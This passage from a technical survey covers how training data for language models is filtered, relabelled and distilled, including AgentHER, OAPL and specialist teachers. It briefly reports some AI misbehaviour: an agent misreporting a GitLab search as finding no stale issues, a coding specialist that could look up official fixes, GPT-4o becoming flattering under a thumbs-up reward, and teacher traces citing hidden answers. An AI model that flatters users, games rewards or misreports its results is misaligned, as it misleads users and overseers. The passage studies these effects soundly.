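Without a cap, the easy problems supply 81% of the data and the hardest 6%. A cap of one output per problem changes these shares to 39% and 25%. It also lowers the overall share of correct outputs from 91% to 68%, because it gives more weight to the hardest problems, where false passes are most common. A team that caps its data therefore needs a stricter check for hard problems.

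Nguyen and Trinh used such a rule in a later dataset. They sampled up to eight attempts at unsolved puzzles and kept at most two new traces per puzzle. If the grid was small or the model rarely solved the puzzle, they treated a single correct attempt as luck and discarded it unless a second attempt was also correct or a program the model wrote for the same rule passed its own check.

Limits on length favour easy problems too. The model produced a correct trace of at most 16,000 tokens for 619 of 935 inputs from ARC's training puzzles, but for only 4 of 113 from the harder evaluation puzzles. In the first dataset, 900 of the 1,036 traces came from the training puzzles, where the model had solved 89% of the inputs with at most two attempts each. After fine-tuning on these traces, the model solved 63 of 172 evaluation inputs in single attempts, compared with 57 before, a difference within its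 normal variation. Little improvement would be expected, because log(1/p) is small on the easy problems that supplied most of the traces. The model's score on the hidden puzzles rose from 26.81 to 44.03, mostly because the team changed how it ran the model.

How far to correct the tilt towards easier problems is less clear. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. They started with one correct output for each of about 15,000 problems. Keeping only the roughly 10,000 problems that a model had solved at least once during RL improved the results, so including the harder ones had not helped. Using as many correct outputs per problem as the RL run had found, about 39,000 in all, improved the results much more. This gave easier problems more weight, but it also made the dataset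 far larger.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang et al., 2026) instead kept the number of samples roughly constant. Student models trained on 500 problems with 128 attempts each did about as well as those trained on 16,000 problems with four attempts each, after the same filtering for correct answers. At this scale, the exact balance between problems may matter less than the arithmetic suggests.

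### How NVIDIA filtered solutions for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model with 550 billion parameters. To help train it, NVIDIA built a reasoning specialist to act as its teacher. The specialist's training data came largely from DeepSeek-V4 models, and NVIDIA filtered that data more strictly for some subjects than for others.

For mathematics, NVIDIA first removed easy problems, which left 95,164. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions with and without tools. A judging model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each solution with a reference answer, and NVIDIA kept only those the model judged correct. This produced 285,516 solutions without tools and 259,915 with tools, about 3.0 and 2.7 per problem on average. A judging model can accept some answers that a rigid matcher would reject.

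The same judge graded the science solutions. NVIDIA drew four solutions for each problem and 16 for harder ones. If one solution in ten is correct, drawing 16 instead of four raises the chance of getting at least one correct solution from 34% to 81%. NVIDIA also drew eight solutions for some problems whose correct solutions tended to exceed 16,000 tokens. Extra sampling corrects the tilt toward easy problems by finding more solutions to hard ones, whereas a cap discards solutions to easy ones.

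NVIDIA collected about 18,000 programming competition problems and generated ten solutions for each. It removed only solutions that failed to compile, so the dataset could contain many wrong programs. A later RL stage for competitive programming did use test cases. The filter for proofs written in ordinary language also did not establish that they were valid. From 5,751 problems, NVIDIA kept 82,737 proofs and reviews of proofs that had the requested structure and did not hit the length limit.

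NVIDIA used much stricter checks on the GPU code it prepared for the main model. Each program had to compile and produce the right numbers, and the team then kept the fastest of the valid candidates. Speed is part of the task, so a test for correctness alone would have let through programs too slow to be of much use.

After SFT and further RL, the reasoning specialist scored 92.5% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, compared with 84.5% for the model it started from. This gain reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't measure how much the filters contributed.

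### The OpenThoughts3 comparison

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters separately while building OpenThoughts3. An earlier dataset in the same series had used answer matching and unit tests to remove wrong solutions. For the new experiments, they generated 63,200 answers, applied one filter at a time, and drew 31,600 of the remaining answers for training. A random half of the original answers served as the baseline. These are the average scores, in per cent, for the filters on mathematics data:

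| Filter | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Non-English answers removed | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Answers with long paragraphs removed | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat the random half, and verification by a GPT model lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. In programming, the best filter was a simple text classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. In science, the best filter kept the longest answers. Neither clearly improved on training on everything.

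Verification may have done harm because it tilts the data towards easy problems. Guha and colleagues had already selected the questions that drew the longest answers, to find hard ones. A verifier passes more answers to the easier questions in such a set, which partly undoes that selection. The experiment did not test this explanation.

NVIDIA's practice and this result are compatible. If a teacher solves 90% of the problems, the verifier in the earlier example raises the share of correct solutions from 90% to 99% and discards about one output in seven. That loss is small, and the filtering probably makes little difference. Filtering discards more on hard problems, where most outputs fail.

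### What students learn from wrong answers

Several newer studies trained students on the outputs that a filter would discard. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained separate students on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones and improved 94.7% as much over the base model.

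The students evidently did not memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base became 21.5 points more accurate on the problems whose wrong solutions it was trained on, compared with 23.3 points for training on correct solutions. Most steps in a failed solution can still be sound, and Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organise long reasoning.

However, the two sets also contained different mixes of problems. Correct solutions come more often from easy problems and wrong ones from hard problems, so the harder problems may have offset some of the harm from errors.

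Adding five wrong solutions for every correct one to a set of 512 correct solutions raised a small student's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong outputs to their 39,000 correct ones, which raised performance outside mathematics to about the level of RL. Both experiments added many more wrong solutions than they had correct ones, so neither shows that a wrong solution is worth as much as another correct one.

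Chandra and colleagues got a very different result on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The base models solved almost none of these puzzles. Three student models solved 16% to 21% after training on 7,131 traces with wrong answers, and 34% to 38% after training on the same number of correct traces. A failed Countdown trace never shows how to reach the target, which is what the student most needs to learn.

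In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted a one-billion-parameter model's real mistakes into six types, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. They then used a program to insert errors of these types into correct GSM8K solutions and carry the consequences through the later steps. Some versions paired a wrong solution with the right final answer, or the reverse. Averaged over all versions, the model solved 43.61% of test problems in at least one of two attempts when trained on clean data, and 13.80% when every training example was corrupt.

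These solutions have only a few steps, so one error affects a large part of each. Each dataset also contained only one type of error, which makes the errors easier to learn than a teacher's more varied mistakes. This probably explains much of the contrast with Yu's results.

RL removed nearly all of the damage. After RL on the original problems, the models reached about 60% at every level of corruption. SFT on eight three-line examples, with incorrect sums such as "655 + 115 = 26", led to 69.30% after RL, compared with 35.00% for RL without SFT. In this setting, SFT mainly taught the layout of an answer, and RL then taught the arithmetic. The result comes from one small model on school mathematics, where RL easily finds correct answers.

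Filtering should therefore matter most when the student can barely do the task, when the generator keeps making the same mistake, or when no RL stage will follow. It matters less for long solutions with scattered errors, especially if discarding those solutions would leave the student with few hard problems. An easy way to test whether filtering helps is to compare training on the filtered data with training on a random sample of equal size, as Guha and colleagues did. Even a perfect correctness filter would not remove unrelated traits that a teacher's text carries.

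### Showing the teacher the answer

An answer check is useful because a model that reaches the right answer without help has probably reasoned well. When no attempt at a hard problem passes, STaR (Zelikman et al.) gives the generator the answer. Almost every output then passes, but the check is no longer useful because the model can copy the answer.

Nguyen and Trinh tested a teacher called dots3 on 16 inputs that their models had not solved. They included the correct output grid in each prompt and told the teacher never to mention it. The teacher produced the right grid for eight inputs, but it mentioned the supplied grid in all eight traces. A student trained on such traces would learn to refer to an answer that its prompt does not contain.

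Searching for telltale phrases did not reliably identify traces that relied on a hint. The team's text filter also flagged between 9% and 21% of correct traces from models that had received no hint, since a model can write about "the expected output" without having seen a hint. One hinted trace still passed the filter and entered the final dataset. Traces can also rely on a hint without mentioning it, by going straight to the right rule without showing how the model found it.

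Removing text from the prompt before training is sometimes reasonable. Deliberative alignment removes a safety policy, which the student can memorise because it is the same for every request. If the removed text is the answer to a puzzle, the student can't learn it in advance, because each puzzle has a different answer.

Nguyen and Trinh instead propose rearranging the puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and a test pair, D, whose output is known. They give the teacher D as a demonstration and use one of the original pairs, such as B, as the new question. The teacher can openly learn from D's output because it is part of the prompt, which the student will also see in training. B's output stays hidden, so the answer check works again. In a pilot, the teacher solved 8 of 12 rearranged puzzles, and all 8 traces passed the filters.

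This only works for tasks that consist of several examples of one rule, so it can't be used on a single mathematics problem, which has no spare pair to swap in. The new question may also be easier than the one the teacher failed, so the method captures something about the rule but doesn't necessarily solve the original question.

Explanations written after the fact are not a safe substitute for reasoning traces, even when they have been verified. Nguyen and Trinh trained one version of their model on 769 of its own traces and 1,284 verified explanations of puzzle rules, which they put where the model's reasoning would normally go. It solved 9 of 172 inputs, compared with 37 for the version trained only on its own traces. It began 149 of the 172 attempts with the words "Solution summary", and none of those 149 was correct. The two training runs also differed in other ways, including batch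 size and maximum length, but the openings suggest that the model had learned to state a rule before working it out.

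## Relabelling and reusing old outputs

Relabelling keeps an existing output and changes the instruction, score or description attached to it. It can make use of outputs that rejection sampling discards because they failed their original task. For example, a wrong answer of "34" can be relabelled as a correct answer to 17 × (6 − 4). Teams can also repair the step where a run went wrong, reuse samples from earlier versions of the model, or write new answers to the prompts in old conversation logs.

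### Hindsight in robotics

The method comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose puck misses the net on the right. A standard RL algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is also a good example of how to hit that spot.

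"Hindsight Experience Replay" (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced an algorithm that stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. This is valid because the goal influences which actions the learner chooses but not how the world responds to them. One test was a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the learner must match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a learner exploring at random almost never succeeds. The standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelled goals solved it up to 50. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using a reward that recorded only success or failure.

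Two features of this setting do not carry over to language models. In the robot tasks, the object's final position is itself the new goal, so relabelling needs no judgement. The algorithm also learns a value for each action and penalises every step before the goal, so wasted moves lower an action's value. SFT has no such penalty and raises the probability of wasted moves along with useful ones.

### Rewriting the instruction

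Arithmetic comes closest to the robot case, because a program can compute the new goal. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the target in the prompt with the result the model reached. If the model had to make 24 from given numbers and made 22, the target becomes 22. RL training then uses the relabelled examples along with the original successes.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2023) applied the idea to general reasoning tasks. The model sampled answers, a script rewrote each instruction to fit the answer, and the model trained on all the pairs. The script considered only whether the answer was correct, so it paired each wrong answer with an instruction to give a wrong answer. An additional loss term made each answer less likely under the other instructions, to stop the model from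 ignoring the instruction. On 12 tasks, the method beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, by 11.2% and training on correct answers alone by 32.6%. It performed about as well as ordinary SFT.

A language model can describe outcomes that no script can. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model the record of an agent's observations and actions and asks what instruction the agent was following. The model can propose an instruction that the agent only started to carry out, so the method needs a further test to select among the proposals.

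### Conditioning on a score

A team can also leave the instruction alone and attach a grade to the output. The model learns what good and bad outputs look like, and at the time of use the prompt asks for a good one. By Bayes' rule, a model that learns the labelled data perfectly will then write output y with probability:

π(y | x, good) = π(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

If "good" means passing a check, the target distribution is exactly the one that rejection sampling produces. The bad outputs don't change this target, but they can help the model learn the difference between good and bad outputs from limited data.

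In *Quark* (2022), Lu and colleagues sort a model's samples into bands by reward, put a token for its band in front of each one, and train the model on all of them. They then generate new samples using the top band's token and repeat the process. NVIDIA's *SteerLM* (2023) uses several grades at once, such as helpfulness and humour, and users can set each grade separately.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a worse and a better answer into one training sequence, preceded by the words "Bad" and "Good". The loss excludes these words. Because the two answers are often similar, the model could do well by copying the first, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens to discourage this. Labellers preferred this model's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a model trained by RL on human feedback, by 45.3% to 30.8%, with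 the rest ties. They also preferred them to summaries from a model trained with a simple grade in front of each answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%. The model therefore seems to learn more from seeing the two answers together than from a grade alone.

Unlike filtering, grading can also teach the model to write bad outputs when prompted for them. Prompting for a higher grade than any in the data may not work, because the model has not been trained on examples of such outputs.

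### Instructions for existing text

Relabelling can start from text that no model wrote, such as a web article on pruning roses, by generating an instruction that the text would answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), from Meta, trained a model on about 3,200 human-written instruction-answer pairs to predict the instruction from the answer. The model then wrote instructions for about 500,000 web passages. A model trained on the original pairs graded the results, and the team kept the best. The final model beat other Llama-based models that had not learned from a stronger model's answers.

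Here people wrote the target and a model wrote only the prompt, which the mask excludes from the loss. A clumsy instruction therefore does less harm than a clumsy answer. But if the target is an article that ends by inviting readers to join a gardening club, and the instruction asks only about roses, the student learns to add invitations nobody asked for.

### AgentHER

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels the failed runs of agents that use websites and software tools. Suppose a user asks for a waterproof jacket in medium for under $80. The agent sets the shop's price filter, finds nothing, removes the filter, and opens all seven waterproof jackets the shop has in medium. It recommends the cheapest, at $86. The run fails because the price is over the limit, but the comparison is complete and correct.

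AgentHER first classifies failed runs, discarding those with serious errors, such as invented observations, and keeping those with minor ones, such as a missed constraint. A language model then lists what the run achieved, using only facts from the recorded observations. GPT-4o-mini uses this list to write a request that the run would satisfy, such as "Which waterproof jacket in medium is the cheapest, and what does it cost?" The new request must sound natural, match the original in complexity and not refer to it.

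The new goal must meet two conditions. First, the agent's observations must support every factual claim that the goal implies. If the agent had opened only three of the seven jackets, nothing would support the word "cheapest". Second, two judges must each rate their confidence that the run successfully demonstrates the goal at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 worked best. One judge is GPT-4o-mini, which scores its own proposal, and the other is Qwen2.5-72B, which reads the whole run. If a proposal fails, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three attempts in all.

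The judges are less independent than this suggests, since one of them also writes the goal. If no proposal passes, the published algorithm can still add one that GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.4 and 0.5, without sending it to Qwen, the second judge.

For the main experiment, Ding used a deliberately weak agent, GPT-3.5-turbo, to collect 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. AgentHER accepted new goals for 2,144 of the failed runs, or 71.5%, which together with the successful runs made a corpus of 2,644. Processing all the failures took 26 minutes and cost $2.98.

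Each relabelled run became an SFT example. It also supplied an unusual preference pair, in which the same run appears under two prompts and the new goal is marked as a better match than the original. The table shows success rates (%) on 200 WebArena tasks that Ding held out from training.

| Training data | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
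| Failed runs with their original goals | 18.0 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Successful runs only | 22.3 | 29.9 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| Successful runs plus workflows drawn from them | 25.6 | 33.4 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| AgentHER | 29.9 | 37.7 | 26.5 | 24.8 |

AgentHER outperformed training on successful runs alone by 7.6 to 8.7 points. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that require calling software services, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 points.

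The new goals account for only part of the improvement. Without the preference pairs, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.0%, so 2.5 points of its 8.7-point gain came from the additional training method. When Ding gave the failed runs random prompts instead of fitting ones, the model scored 20.4%, higher than with successful runs alone. It evidently learned something even from mislabelled runs, perhaps how to operate the websites. Accurate relabelling still mattered most, since fitting goals added another 6.1 points and removing the confidence threshold lowered the score by 4.2.

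The gain also depended on the kind of failure. Relabelling unfinished runs helped most, adding 11.0 points, while relabelling runs that ended in tool errors added only 2.0, because a crash leaves little to describe. Two further rounds, in which the newly trained model collected its own failures, added 1.4 and 0.3 points. The share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%, so the method may help less with agents that already succeed at most of their tasks.

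### When the goal fits but the actions do not

In the jacket example, the agent first filtered for prices under $80, which made sense for the original request but not for the new one. A student trained on the relabelled run learns to set an arbitrary price filter and then remove it. If the agent's reasoning mentions "the $80 limit", the student also learns to refer to a limit that isn't in its prompt. Traces from a teacher that has seen the answer can cause a similar problem if they refer to the answer.

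One of the two accepted examples that Ding prints has a more serious fault. The user asked for open issues on a GitLab project with no update in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues but kept the 8 that had been updated in that period, instead of those that had not. It then reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". Ding treats the run as a sound search that happened to find nothing, but the other 3 issues were presumably the ones the user wanted.

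The new goal is a request for all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. The judges approved it with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91 because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues with those details. But the run still contains the unnecessary filter, and its final summary counts only 8. A student trained on this run would learn to give a partial list when a user asks for every item.

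Three annotators rated 97.1% of 137 accepted WebArena pairs as valid, which suggests that outright mismatches between a run and its new goal are rare. However, they judged whether the run correctly and completely demonstrated the new goal, not whether it did so efficiently.

Running the agent again on the new task would remove most traces of the old one. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* after a language model rewrites the task to fit a failed run, and about half of the failures become passes. They use the new runs to build a written knowledge base that the agent consults, not to train its weights, but the same check could precede SFT. It requires another run per example, whereas AgentHER needs no further access to the websites.

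### Repairing the decision that failed

Repair keeps the user's original request and replaces the faulty action. In the GitLab run, the repaired example would keep the request and the list of 11 issues as context, and its target would be a filter for issues with no recent update. This teaches the student the skill the agent lacked, whereas the relabelled version teaches an easier task. Unlike relabelling, repair requires finding the decision that caused the failure and knowing what the agent should have done.

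Motif Technologies describes this approach in *Motif 3* (2026), its report on an open model with 314 billion parameters. The company trained a preliminary model with SFT and used it to identify failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful agent runs. It then generated related situations and obtained a corrected action or continuation for each, given the full history up to that point. The company used the preliminary model only to build the dataset, and trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint on these examples, complete runs and other data.

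Generating related situations helps prevent the student from memorising a single correction. A student trained only on the GitLab example might learn to reverse date filters, but one also trained on examples with price and file size filters is more likely to learn to check a filter's direction. The report doesn't compare training with and without the repaired decisions, so their contribution to the final model is unknown.

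### Samples from earlier checkpoints

Samples from an earlier checkpoint need no new labels, only the importance ratio to correct for how often the old policy produced them. For any reward R, weighting old samples by this ratio gives the new policy's average reward:

average over π of R(y) = average over π_old of [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] × R(y)

The equation is exact, but the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token is 1% more likely under the new policy, the ratio for a 1,000-token output is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If every token is 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004.

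Real differences vary from token to token and partly cancel, but the spread of the weights still grows with output length. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Weighted outputs of 1,000 tokens each then carry about 67% as much information as the same number of fresh outputs. At 10,000 tokens each, the figure is about 2%, because a few outputs with huge weights dominate the average.

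Teams often weight each token separately, limit the weights and restrict the age of the samples. For its RL runs, *Motif 3* used a replay buffer, a store of recent samples tagged with the version of the model that generated them. It discarded samples more than one update old and kept token weights between 0.2 and 5.0. These limits make training more stable but introduce some error into the correction.

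Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid the weights altogether. They compare their method, OAPL, with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. OAPL also draws a group, but from an older copy of the model, and minimises a squared error:

L = Σ ( β log[ π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] − [ r(y) − V ] )²

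V = β log( average of exp(r / β) over the group )

Here r is the reward, and β controls how far the new policy may move from the old one. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 1. Then V is about 0.36. The loss is smallest when the new policy makes each correct answer about 1.9 times as likely as the old policy did (log 1.9 ≈ 0.64) and each wrong answer about 0.7 times as likely.

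This target does not depend on which policy generated the answers, so old samples need no reweighting. The probability ratio also enters the loss only through its logarithm, so an output whose probability has risen 22,000-fold contributes 10 to the calculation instead of multiplying an update by 22,000.

OAPL scored higher than GRPO on all three competition mathematics benchmarks with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though it trained on older answers. OAPL refreshed the copy of the model that generated its training answers only every 50 updates, while GRPO used answers at most one update old and applied importance weights. OAPL's outputs also stayed more varied, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

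For programming, the researchers generated eight answers per prompt and trained on them for about 400 updates without generating new ones, then repeated the process with a smaller set of prompts. The resulting model used about 200,000 samples and matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO and used 650,000. This comparison is weaker than the mathematical one because the researchers couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and used the lower score they measured, and because they reported the best of four checkpoints of their own model.

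These results show that a lag of several hundred updates can be harmless, but they do not justify training on every old sample. OAPL needs the probability the old policy assigned to each answer, and it empties its store whenever it refreshes the copy, so each group comes from one policy. The RL algorithms in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* lost accuracy at far shorter lags, so how long samples remain useful depends heavily on the loss.

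### Conversations and edits from deployment

A deployed model's logs contain prompts from real users. *WildChat* (2024) is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in return for agreeing to share their transcripts. Ettinger and colleagues reused about 83,000 WildChat prompts to train the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, pairing them with new reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1.

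In a test on a smaller mixture, adding prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 39.2% to 44.2%. The score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 19.0% to 38.5%, but one programming score fell from 35.4% to 28.7%. The test also increased the amount of data, so the gain may not come entirely from using real prompts.

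Old prompts stay useful longer than old answers. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. It also regenerated OpenThoughts3 reasoning traces that had stopped at the original 16,000-token limit, raising the limit to 32,000. Replacing answers is harder in a conversation with several turns. If the user's second message is "Shorter, please" and the new first answer is already short, the message no longer makes sense.

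Logs are a biased sample of what people need. WildChat's users came to a free chatbot on a site for machine-learning developers, so they were probably more technical than the general public. People also stop asking for things that a model does badly, which leaves few examples of the tasks where it most needs to improve. Other requests are common but useless for training, so Ettinger and colleagues sorted WildChat's prompts by topic and removed or reduced repeated greetings and requests for images, which their model can't produce. In informal tests, this improved the model's behaviour.

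Edits carry more information than prompts because when a user corrects a drafted email before sending it, the draft and the corrected version form a preference pair. But users tend to edit drafts that are nearly right and abandon the bad ones, so the pairs include few of the worst failures. Many edits also add facts that weren't available to the model. If the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because a colleague is away, training on the edit teaches the model to guess.

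Approval is an even less reliable guide. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become flattering. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Users who agree to share their conversations cannot consent on behalf of other people, such as a colleague whose email they paste in or a patient whose notes they include. Removing names may not be enough if other details identify these people. If a user later withdraws consent, the conversation can be deleted from the dataset, but its effect on a model already trained on it is hard to remove. Writing new answers to old prompts doesn't remove the private details, because they are usually in the prompt, and the new answer may repeat them.

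## Traces from specialist models

A developer can also take training data from specialists, which are copies of its own model, each trained intensively on one kind of task. The developer then uses the specialists to train a single general model and releases only that model to users. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each went through SFT on data from its own domain, then RL with rewards designed for that domain.

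A specialist usually descends from the same weights as the student, so its text is more likely than an outside teacher's to be familiar to the student. The developer can also read the specialist's probabilities for every token, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide.

### Why developers train specialists separately

Training on every task at once can improve one skill while weakening another, which Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect. Joint training also leaves fewer prompts for each task in a batch. Before it turned to specialists, NVIDIA ran a joint RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra with 8,192 outputs per batch, 16 for each prompt. Each batch therefore had 512 prompts, or about 34 for each of the stage's 15 task areas if the prompts were divided equally.

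Different domains also need different training. NVIDIA's software specialist worked in code repositories for up to 200 turns and earned a reward if hidden tests passed. The team had to delete later versions of the code from each repository so the specialist couldn't look up the official fix. NVIDIA's factuality specialist learned to decline questions when it was unsure. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for short and long reasoning, with different length penalties. Separate runs let teams work in parallel and change one recipe without affecting the others.

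Joint training isn't always worse, though. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the specialists' improvement over their common starting model a single model could recover. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by RL on three domains at once recovered 102.3% in one setup and 100.3% in another. But the largest projects cover ten or more domains, and dilution and scheduling are harder problems there.

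### Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers

The older way to combine specialists is ordinary SFT. Each specialist answers prompts from its own domain, filters remove bad answers, and the general model trains on what remains. The team needs to run the specialists only once and can inspect and reuse the resulting dataset.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a test on the earlier DeepSeek-V2.5. Training it on data from expert checkpoints instead of short reasoning examples significantly improved its results in programming and mathematics, but made its answers much longer. DeepSeek therefore chose settings for V3 that balanced accuracy against length.

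According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek began work on its next model, R1, by running SFT and RL for reasoning. It then went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples. A last round of RL covered a wider range of prompts. Because the second SFT stage started from the base model, R1 inherited nothing directly from the weights of the earlier reasoning checkpoint.

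DeepSeek-V3.2 extended the design to several domains. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) cites it as a pipeline that trains domain experts and distils their skills back into a general model. V3.2 also had an RL stage that mixed the domains. DeepSeek kept most of this pipeline for V4 but replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation.

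Other developers still use SFT to combine specialist models. Xie and colleagues name Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash as recent examples. They list GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use on-policy distillation instead.

### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's text and computes how probable it would have found each token at that point. With p as the student's probabilities and q as the teacher's, the score of token yₜ is:

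sₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative scores. Suppose a student answers "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" by subtracting first, and writes "6 − 4 = 2, and 17 × 2 = 34". The table gives invented probabilities for three tokens in this answer.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
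|---|---|---|---|
| "6", the start of the answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| "2", after "6 − 4 =" | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| "34", after "17 × 2 =" | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

The teacher assigns almost all of the penalty to the decision to subtract first. It gives little or no penalty to the final "34", which is the wrong answer but follows correctly from the line before it. An answer check would show only that the whole attempt failed.

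Thinking Machines observed the same pattern in a real example, a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

Averaged over the student's own choices, the negative of this score is the reverse KL divergence:

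KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log( p(z) / q(z) )

SFT on a teacher's samples lowers KL(q ‖ p) instead. In the earlier example, the teacher continued "17 × 6" with "is", "=" or "equals" at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. KL(q ‖ p) is therefore 0.405, and the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is 0.373. The two values are close here, but SFT trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write, whereas the reverse divergence penalises the student for writing what the teacher is unlikely to write.

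The student can therefore settle on one good way of answering. However, the teacher can't reward the opening of a good solution if the student almost never writes it, so Thinking Machines uses SFT first.

### What it saves

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that SFT alone would need about two million examples to reach 70%. Distillation used a ninth as many computing operations as the extra SFT would have if the examples already existed, and a thirtieth as many if the team also had to generate them.

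The two-million figure is an extrapolation, and the comparison covers only the step from 60% to 70%. Both routes first need the 400,000 examples. If that stage is included, the company's figures give a total saving of about 3.4 times with existing examples and 4.4 times without.

To compare on-policy distillation with RL, Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team rather than extrapolating. The Qwen team started with a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

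Another of the company's experiments is closer to the specialist design. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. RL uses most of its computation to search for a strategy that works, while distillation passes on only the strategy it found. The saving therefore applies only to the transfer, since the specialist must still be trained by RL first.

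### Several teachers and one student

The version with several specialists adds up one divergence per teacher:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p ‖ qᵢ)

The weight wᵢ sets the importance of teacher i. In practice, each prompt goes only to the teacher for its domain. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats this choice of teacher as the common element in the published designs, which otherwise differ considerably.

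Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters and twelve specialists: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preferences and safety. The table compares it with three other recent models.

| Model | Teachers | What the loss compares | Reward for correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | RL and SFT specialists, and a copy of the student | The token the student sampled | Added by default |
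| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | The whole vocabulary | Not in the stated objective |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | The whole vocabulary | None |
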